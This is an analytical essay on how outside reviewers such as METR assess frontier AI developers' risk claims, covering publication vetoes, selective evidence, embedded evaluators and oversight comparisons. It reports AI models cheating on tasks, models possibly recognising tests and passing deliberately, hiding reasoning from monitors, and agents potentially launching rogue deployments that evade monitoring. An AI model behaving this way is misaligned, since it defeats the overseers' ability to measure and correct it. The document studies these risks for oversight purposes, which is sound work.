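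The agreements that followed were better than the reported demands. On 15 October Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings, though evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers still need approval to publish. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much broader, because it covers all such results, whether or not they contain confidential information.

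A veto also makes the published reports less believable. Suppose a developer commissions three independent reviews of a model with a serious fault, and each review has a 60% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one review misses it is about 78% (1 − 0.6³), and the developer could publish only that one. A reader who thought there had been a single review would put the chance of a miss at 40%. Announcing every review when it begins would make this selection easy to spot.

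### Meeting the developers' reasons

Developers want control over text for reasons that a contract can mostly meet without giving them a veto.

| Developer's concern | Term that meets it | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| A report could reveal trade secrets | The developer can remove listed kinds of information, and the report marks each removal | Removing a conclusion because it is unfavourable |
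| An evaluator could take secrets to a rival | Named individuals may not work at a competitor during the review or for a set time afterwards | Barring the whole organisation from reviewing others |
| The report could contain factual errors | The developer gets two weeks to comment and can publish a reply | Approving the wording |
| The report could help an attacker | Vetted specialists remove hazardous details | Hiding the fact that the model has the capability |
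| The reviewer is new and doesn't know the company's models | A smaller first project, with comments on the draft | Blocking publication |

The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But approving a report's text does not prevent this sort of theft, which calls for security measures that a reviewer needs anyway.

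Trade secrets are the hardest to handle because they can also be evidence about risk. Suppose a reviewer finds that a secret training method causes a model to hide its reasoning. If she published the effect without the method, other experts couldn't check whether the method caused it. The contract could let a government institute or a second cleared reviewer read her full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports her conclusion.

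### When the two sides disagree

Delaying a report can be as effective as vetoing it. If a developer takes 60 days to clear a report but releases the model after ten days, the finding comes too late to affect the release. METR's proposed terms therefore include timely publication. A stronger contract would let the reviewer publish if the developer hasn't requested specific removals within, say, ten working days.

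The developer and the reviewer may still disagree about whether to redact a particular passage. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. With these rights, reviewers can warn readers that something is missing, but they can't restore it. An arbiter with security clearance could read the passage and decide whether it contains a secret of the kind the contract lists. Until the arbiter decides, the reviewer should be able to publish the rest.

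A reviewer also needs to know that a disagreement won't end her access. METR's experience is somewhat reassuring. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR reviewed two parts of the August report and gained employee-level access. In October it published new weaknesses that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR the following month.

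METR is unusually well known and well funded, and dropping it would attract attention. Even so, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report. A smaller reviewer would probably feel more pressure, so her contract should guarantee her access until the end of the agreed term, whatever she publishes within the contract's rules.

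## Reviewing from a developer's briefing

An advisory body works from what the developer gives it. The developer writes up its case, usually as a report with test results, an argument and a conclusion. The members read it or hear a presentation, ask questions and give an opinion, which the developer can ignore.

A developer's written case can be careful and detailed. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) divides its argument into eight numbered claims. It also lists its limitations and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. A reader can accept some claims and dispute others, but Anthropic chose the evidence presented for each.

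The company often decides whether to ask for advice. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Governments can also set up advisory bodies whose members the companies don't choose, such as the EU's scientific panel on AI.

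### What a briefing does well

Reviewing from a developer's briefing is quick. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised its report, and METR finished an updated review by 4 March. A review that needed new experiments could rarely be finished in three weeks.

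Senior experts are also more likely to take part. A virologist who runs her own laboratory probably won't spend three months inside an AI company, but she may give up two days to read its case. She is well placed to notice if the threat model leaves out the easiest route to a weapon, though much less likely to find a bug in the scoring program.

The developer exposes few secrets. For the Opus 4.6 review, a small team at METR saw some unpublished material, but nothing that would have let a thief copy the model.

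Companies may also admit more in private. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR seems to have been right to become slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments.

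### How selection weakens the evidence

Suppose a developer has run ten independent tests on a model. The model passes a test if the test finds no dangerous capability. A dangerous model passes each test with probability 0.7, and a safe one with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because tests sometimes raise false alarms. Before seeing any results, the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

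Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind. If *a* is the chance of getting this evidence from a dangerous model, and *b* is the chance of getting it from a safe one, the new chance of danger is:

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

For ten passes out of ten, *a* is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and *b* is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. The new chance of danger is 0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.539), or about 0.5%.

| What the reviewer sees | *a* (dangerous) | *b* (safe) | New chance of danger |
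|---|---|---|---|
| The full record, with ten passes | 0.028 | 0.599 | 0.5% |
| The full record, with nine passes and one failure | 0.121 | 0.315 | 4.1% |
| Three passes, on tests the reviewer picked | 0.343 | 0.857 | 4.3% |
| Three passes, picked by the developer from its results | 0.998 | 1.000 | 10.0% |

In the last row, the developer needs only three passes among its ten results, and a dangerous model produces at least three passes 99.8% of the time. The reviewer would almost certainly see the same evidence whether or not the model was dangerous, so she has learned almost nothing from it.

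In the second row, a full record with one failure is much better evidence of safety than three hand-picked passes. A developer with a safe model therefore gains by showing the failure, as long as the reviewer understands why the full record is better evidence.

The reviewer's conclusion also depends on what she knows about how the company chose which results to show. Suppose she knows that the company ran ten tests and shows every pass. If it shows three, the other seven must have failed. A safe model would fail that many less than once in ten million times, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises above 99.9%. If the company had instead picked three passes to keep the presentation short, the chance would still be 10%.

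A developer can create this problem without being dishonest. An employee preparing a briefing may leave out a test that crashed or gave a confusing result. If dangerous models produce more confusing results than safe ones, leaving those results out removes some of the evidence of danger.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Real tests often share a harness or a marking program, so one fault can affect all of them. In the extreme case, a model either passes all ten or fails all ten, and ten results provide no more evidence than one. Ten passes would then reduce the chance of danger only to 7.6%. The developer's selection of results would not weaken the evidence further, because a model that failed one test would have failed them all, leaving the developer no passes to show.

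Suppose instead that one dangerous model in five recognises the tests and deliberately passes them all, while the other four behave as before. Ten passes on the full record now leave a 4.0% chance that the model is dangerous, eight times the original figure. Twenty passes in a row would raise it to 5.9%, because a safe model would probably have set off a false alarm by then. More tests of the same kind can't solve this problem, so the reviewer needs a different kind, such as fine-tuning the model to bring out any capabilities it may be withholding.

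### What METR learned from Anthropic's briefings

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of how much a reviewer can do with a good briefing. The first covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) presents the exercise as practice for duties the company may later have under its safety policy. Anthropic argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking misaligned actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

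METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, an internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR's main objection was that a model could have learned to act on misaligned goals without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

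METR's questions turned out to be as useful as the documents. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

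METR tried to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person this way, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. These estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors.

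METR said at the time that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. This is a serious limit, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic gamed the review. The correction about training pressure suggests that Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistakes.

For Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more reservations about the argument. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognise artificial scenarios. It marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

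METR also had its own evidence. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and different checks for the two models. But it gave METR grounds to question Anthropic's claim that training had largely succeeded in giving the model a good character, and made METR harder to mislead than a reviewer who had only Anthropic's results.

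The weakest evidence in these reports was a staff survey. Anthropic's usual tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

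METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it. Employees could tell from the wording of one table that the company didn't expect to see the capabilities in question. Anthropic also followed up only on the worrying answers, so an employee who had been too optimistic about safety would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

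The survey also shows how a reviewer can pass on a developer's mistake. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five employees had changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The company had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR learned of the error only because it returned to the survey and Anthropic gave it more detail. Even then, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

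METR still accepted the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded by its own tests and because the model had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating an important field. The executive summary of METR's earlier sabotage review (METR, 2026) makes a similar point about several weeks of public use.

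Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release. If METR had read the same briefing while Anthropic was still deciding whether to launch Opus 4.6, it might have advised that the company hadn't made its case. A reader who sees only that METR agreed with the conclusion could easily miss this.

### When the reviewer sees more

Anthropic's August 2026 report led to two METR reviews with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during the company's publication review.

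The second review covered automated research and drew on METR's 11-week assessment inside Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had set its threshold at AI letting it make two years of progress in one, and said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

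In the spring, working from a briefing on the February report, METR could say that the evidence was too weak to support the company's claim. After 11 weeks with internal data, it could go further and say that the company's claim might be false. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and the threshold had changed in between, but a reviewer working from a briefing can rarely conclude that a claim might be false.

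Readers benefited less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's willingness to disagree about the threshold partly answers these critics. But readers had to take METR's word for the redacted parts, much as an advisory body had to take the developer's.

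Expertise limits these reviews as well. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacks the relevant expertise. SecureBio has that expertise, but its lower-tier access at Anthropic is closer to a briefing than to METR's employee-level access. That could be enough for a biologist to judge whether a test reflects real laboratory work, but it would be much less useful for checking whether the company's safeguards had worked as described.

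Developers can miss faults in their own biological safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. An adviser briefed during those months would probably have heard a sincere but incorrect account of the filters. Asking the same staff more questions might not have helped, because they didn't know about the gap either. A sample of conversations that should have triggered the filters would have been more likely to reveal it.

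### A voluntary board that criticised Microsoft

The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows how much an advisory body can achieve and how easily it can disappear. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and security specialists from private companies, most of whom had other full-time jobs. The government modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but unlike that board, it could only ask witnesses for evidence, not compel them to give it.

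About 80 organisations agreed to give the board information for its first report, in July 2022. The report covered a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software used in a vast number of products. The board warned that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. A year later, it described how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods, such as obtaining login codes sent by text message.

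The board's third report was its most critical. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

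The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct a public statement. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It later found no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but left its explanation online. The board repeatedly asked whether Microsoft would correct it, and the company did so in March 2024, shortly before the board's report came out.

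The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know. Legal powers to demand records wouldn't have helped, because the necessary records didn't exist, but they could have helped with a less cooperative company. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to provide evidence. Congress didn't pass the proposal.

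The board also never published a review of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The president had ordered the board to start with that attack, but it examined Log4j instead.

In late 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into American telephone companies. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board, and the investigation was left unfinished. It did not end because a company withdrew its cooperation. An executive order had established the board, so the next administration could dismiss its members with a memo.

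An AI advisory body can't count on repeating the board's success with Microsoft. The victims of that intrusion had their own records, and one of them, the State Department, was the first to notice the attack. The board could therefore compare the company's account with outside evidence. When an AI developer tests an unreleased model, usually no victims or customers hold a second set of records, so the advisers need another way to find out what the developer left out.

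### Repairs that need no legal powers

Advisers need a full index of test runs as much as any other reviewer, and they should get it before they see any results. Each entry needs only the date, the model version, the test, the harness, the computing budget, the score, and whether the run finished. The index contains no dangerous answers and few secrets, so a company would struggle to justify withholding it on security grounds. Advisers can compare it with records of computing use to see whether any large runs are missing. In the ten-test example, the reviewer could see from the index that seven results were missing from the slides.

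The advisers should then choose which runs to open, most of them at random. If the index lists 200 runs and the scoring program scored ten of them wrongly, a random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance. The developer should freeze the index before the advisers choose, and shouldn't know the choices in advance. The advisers can also open a few runs that look odd, such as one that stopped early. Sampling works well for finding scattered errors, but if the same weak harness affected every run, the advisers would need someone who could recognise it from the transcripts.

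Important answers should be in writing, because a written answer is easier to check and harder to reinterpret later. The questions also have to be specific. Anthropic's 2025 checklist included questions about whether the company knew of capabilities available only through tools it hadn't shared, and whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. A company could truthfully answer "yes" to "do you believe the model is safe?" without revealing either. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

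METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers. This takes almost no effort and gives an engineer who knows that an answer is wrong a chance to object, but it works only if she has a safe way to do so.

A senior executive should sign a statement that the evidence is complete. The statement should describe how the executive checked and be specific enough to be proved false, such as "This index includes every run of these ten tests on any version of the model since 1 March, including abandoned runs." An executive who must sign personally has a reason to ask staff what is missing, and if the statement is wrong, the company can't say that nobody had asked. The signature can't reveal a fault that nobody at the company has noticed, such as the classifier gap, and a company prepared to falsify the index could also sign a false statement.

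The advisers also need to publish their disagreements. If a panel of nine splits six to three and the summary reads "the panel found the case persuasive", it leaves out the split, which a decision-maker would want to know about. The report could give the vote on each claim and include the minority's reasons in its own words.

Disagreements can disappear from a review when the developer improves its report in response to criticism. According to a METR footnote, an earlier version of the 2025 pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the others. METR's 2026 practice of publishing both the original and updated reviews makes such changes easier to see, and METR advises readers to refer to the original. For example, the original review of the February section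 on automated research lists the missing survey answer as a significant issue, while the updated version moves it to an appendix.

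## Working inside the company with its consent

A reviewer with deep access can test unreleased models, open internal records and question staff, rather than rely on the evidence that the developer picks for a briefing. But the company decides whether to grant this access, and its agreement with the reviewer determines how much of what she learns can be made public. METR's work in 2026 provides most of the public evidence on how such agreements turn out.

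### A pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving.

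In its Frontier Risk Report, METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

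METR assessed companies rather than individual models. A test before release covers one model at one moment, but staff may already have used that model for months, and some models never go on sale. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the breadth of this analysis and the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the report for its supporters and had reason to present the project well, but the claim is plausible. Whether agents could act unnoticed inside a company depends on their permissions and on who monitors them, which a reviewer can't learn by sending questions to a model.

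METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies could not veto. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

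METR also described several weaknesses in this process, including that a company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. If six companies joined a similar pilot and two left because METR found serious problems, readers would see a report on four companies and not know that two had left. Even if no company leaves, the option to do so gives each one some power over the reviewer, who could lose weeks of work.

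METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping weakly supported claims is good editing, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a government deciding which developer to examine more closely would want to know which had the weakest safeguards.

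### Eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear with little time to test for them or build safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of work for one person.

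METR's summary of what it could see, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them;
- past improvements in the efficiency of training, and in how well the company used its computers and data;
- the computing power used for training in each of many areas;
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances;
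- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on AI agents over time;
- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped it, and documents about research that AI had done by itself;
- about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics.

METR could ask for what it wanted, but it couldn't always see the information directly, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow". It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who met its staff often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration. Their help must have saved a lot of time, but it meant that Anthropic employees prepared much of the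 evidence about their own company.

Much of the public evidence comes from a benchmark index. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this scale before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the pace would have increased by a factor of 1.9.

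| Evidence | Speed-up | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| The same comparison with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The result depends heavily on the method |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than others |
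| Anthropic's figure in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | It leaves out newer, unreleased models |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Staff answered quick, informal polls |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind it |

METR's overall judgment applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate of 1.4 falls outside the 95% interval in the first row because that interval covers the scatter in the data under one method but not doubt about whether the method is right. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore better to quote.

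Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mainly helping researchers, not making the most important contributions by itself. METR saw no convincing evidence of a limit that would stop further progress within 12 months, but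 had little confidence in that finding.

According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the estimate could be too low if some growth rates are still rising or if the index understates the models' real-world effect. It could instead be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. In the example above, if normal growth was 12 points a year but growth in the earlier period was only 10, the true speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

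Access to unreleased models made a large difference. METR received results for three models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and a reviewer outside the company could not have known how well they did. thezvi points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to sustain.

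METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress has depended on ever more computing power. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although some disagreement remained. Their initial doubt makes the finding somewhat more believable than if they had set out to find a doubling.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. The public report, from August, acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close it was to 2 and how unsure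 the company was. As *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) notes, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. A reviewer who saw only that report would have had no reason to suspect this.

### The dispute over the missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the version for publication. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

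Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the pilot earlier in the year, METR had reported almost no important omissions. This is probably because METR was now judging how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so it needed to know how Anthropic builds them, which is what competitors most want to learn. The pilot examined whether agents could escape notice, for which METR needed to know about monitoring and permissions.

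Six weeks before the report came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, had argued for publishing such evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify cleanly, so she wants outside investigators to work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

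Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. And the public could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones by examining how they reached their verdicts. Cotra accepts that some trade secrets must be left out. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but omitted its prompts and code.

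Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for managing severe risks), defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the missing evidence made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rapid acceleration is dangerous, helping competitors achieve it would increase the danger. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

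Part of the disagreement is about what competitors would do with the information. Cotra says that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, and she wants them to learn more about safety that way. McCandlish fears that they would learn how to speed up from the same documents. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what a company publishes. Competitors might become safer if Anthropic published a better way of catching misbehaving agents, whereas a more efficient training method would mostly help them move faster.

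Much of the evidence about acceleration falls between a safety method and a training recipe. METR's full report estimated how much of the improvement came from computing power, data and better algorithms. A competitor could learn from that breakdown where to invest, but not how to get the same results. A description of the algorithms would help the competitor far more. McCandlish's defence is therefore strong for the algorithms but weaker for the percentages, particularly if METR could publish them as broad ranges.

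His defence also combines public safety with the company's commercial interests. Anthropic was planning to sell shares on the stock market later that month, so it had a financial interest in keeping its methods secret and in how investors saw its risks. That interest doesn't show that it removed anything for the wrong reason, but readers can't tell which passages would have endangered the public and which would only have cost the company money. Anthropic could have labelled each removal with its reason, at little risk to the public or itself.

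Without the evidence, readers can put more weight on some of METR's findings than on others. The growth in benchmark scores is the easiest to assess, because METR published the estimate, its interval and the results of other methods. The finding about the share due to AI depends much more on METR's judgment. The finding that there were no bottlenecks is weaker still, because METR doubted it and, according to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

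### Anthropic's three tiers of access

McCandlish was careful to distinguish this study from the embedded evaluators Anthropic announced on 15 October. Work on the study had begun earlier, and its terms gave Anthropic a much broader right to remove information. Reuters describes the three tiers of the embedding scheme as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What the evaluator needs for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
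| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can make limited redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. At Anthropic, its six evaluators have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the risk assessment teams. They can write about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Staff can talk to them as colleagues, so an evaluator may hear over lunch about a problem that nobody would have put in a briefing.

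SecureBio, which is in the first tier, shows how an evaluator might move up. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. A trial period is sensible for an organisation that will handle secrets, but because Anthropic judges the trial, SecureBio might reasonably wonder whether a harsh review would count against it. Anthropic could remove that doubt by publishing the conditions for moving up in advance, such as meeting the deadline and leaking nothing.

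Clubic lists four qualities that Anthropic wants in an evaluator: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Clubic says independence means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. METR largely meets this standard, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that METR uses free access to companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. First-tier evaluators don't yet have the freedom to publish that Anthropic considers necessary.

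In the third tier, special rules apply to customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Reuters describes these as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as material that Anthropic can redact. Both may be true, because Anthropic sometimes shares architecture details and could then require METR to redact them. The difference matters because evaluators can tell readers whether the withheld information affected their conclusions only if they have seen it. Otherwise, they can only report that it was missing.

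These categories are far narrower than "any non-public information". If the same limits had applied to the acceleration study, METR might have been able to publish its figures on data and algorithms, since neither clearly concerns architecture. But Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. How much the scheme improves on the earlier terms therefore depends on the exact wording of the categories and on how Anthropic applies them to embarrassing findings.

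The embedded team has not yet tested this publicly. On 23 November, less than six weeks after the announcement, METR's list of updates contained no report from the team. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the acceleration study, but it would be early for a team still getting to know the company to publish.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so the examiners work on site and try to spot dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and access by consent still lacks some of what bank examiners have.

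METR's evaluators can see only what their agreement covers. Their main power is to publish, and they can't order Anthropic to do anything. By contrast, US federal law lets bank examiners inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its practices.

Secrecy does more harm in the AI case than in banking. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, but the public still gets some protection because the regulator can act on them. If METR finds a danger and Anthropic redacts the evidence, no regulator can act on the full version. The banking comparison therefore supports publishing the evidence, or having a government body read the unredacted report, more than it supports keeping evidence inside the company.

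In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, while large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If the company produces 500 relevant documents a week and each takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 250 hours. Six people working 40 hours each have only 240, which would leave no time for tests or interviews.

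Krell calls the likely result "sampling error dressed up as assurance", which would be fair if the team read whatever documents were available and then vouched for the company. But six people can learn a great deal about a well-chosen question, as METR's smaller team did in the acceleration study. They can also choose documents at random and publish how many they read. Readers should treat such a report as evidence about the subjects the team examined, and ask for a list of those it didn't cover.

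Bank regulators also rotate their examiners so that nobody spends too long with the same bank. Rotation is harder at AI developers because few people have the skills, each newcomer needs months to learn the company's systems, and everyone who leaves takes secrets to the next job. One workable schedule would replace two of the six evaluators every six months, so that each stays for 18 months and four experienced people always remain.

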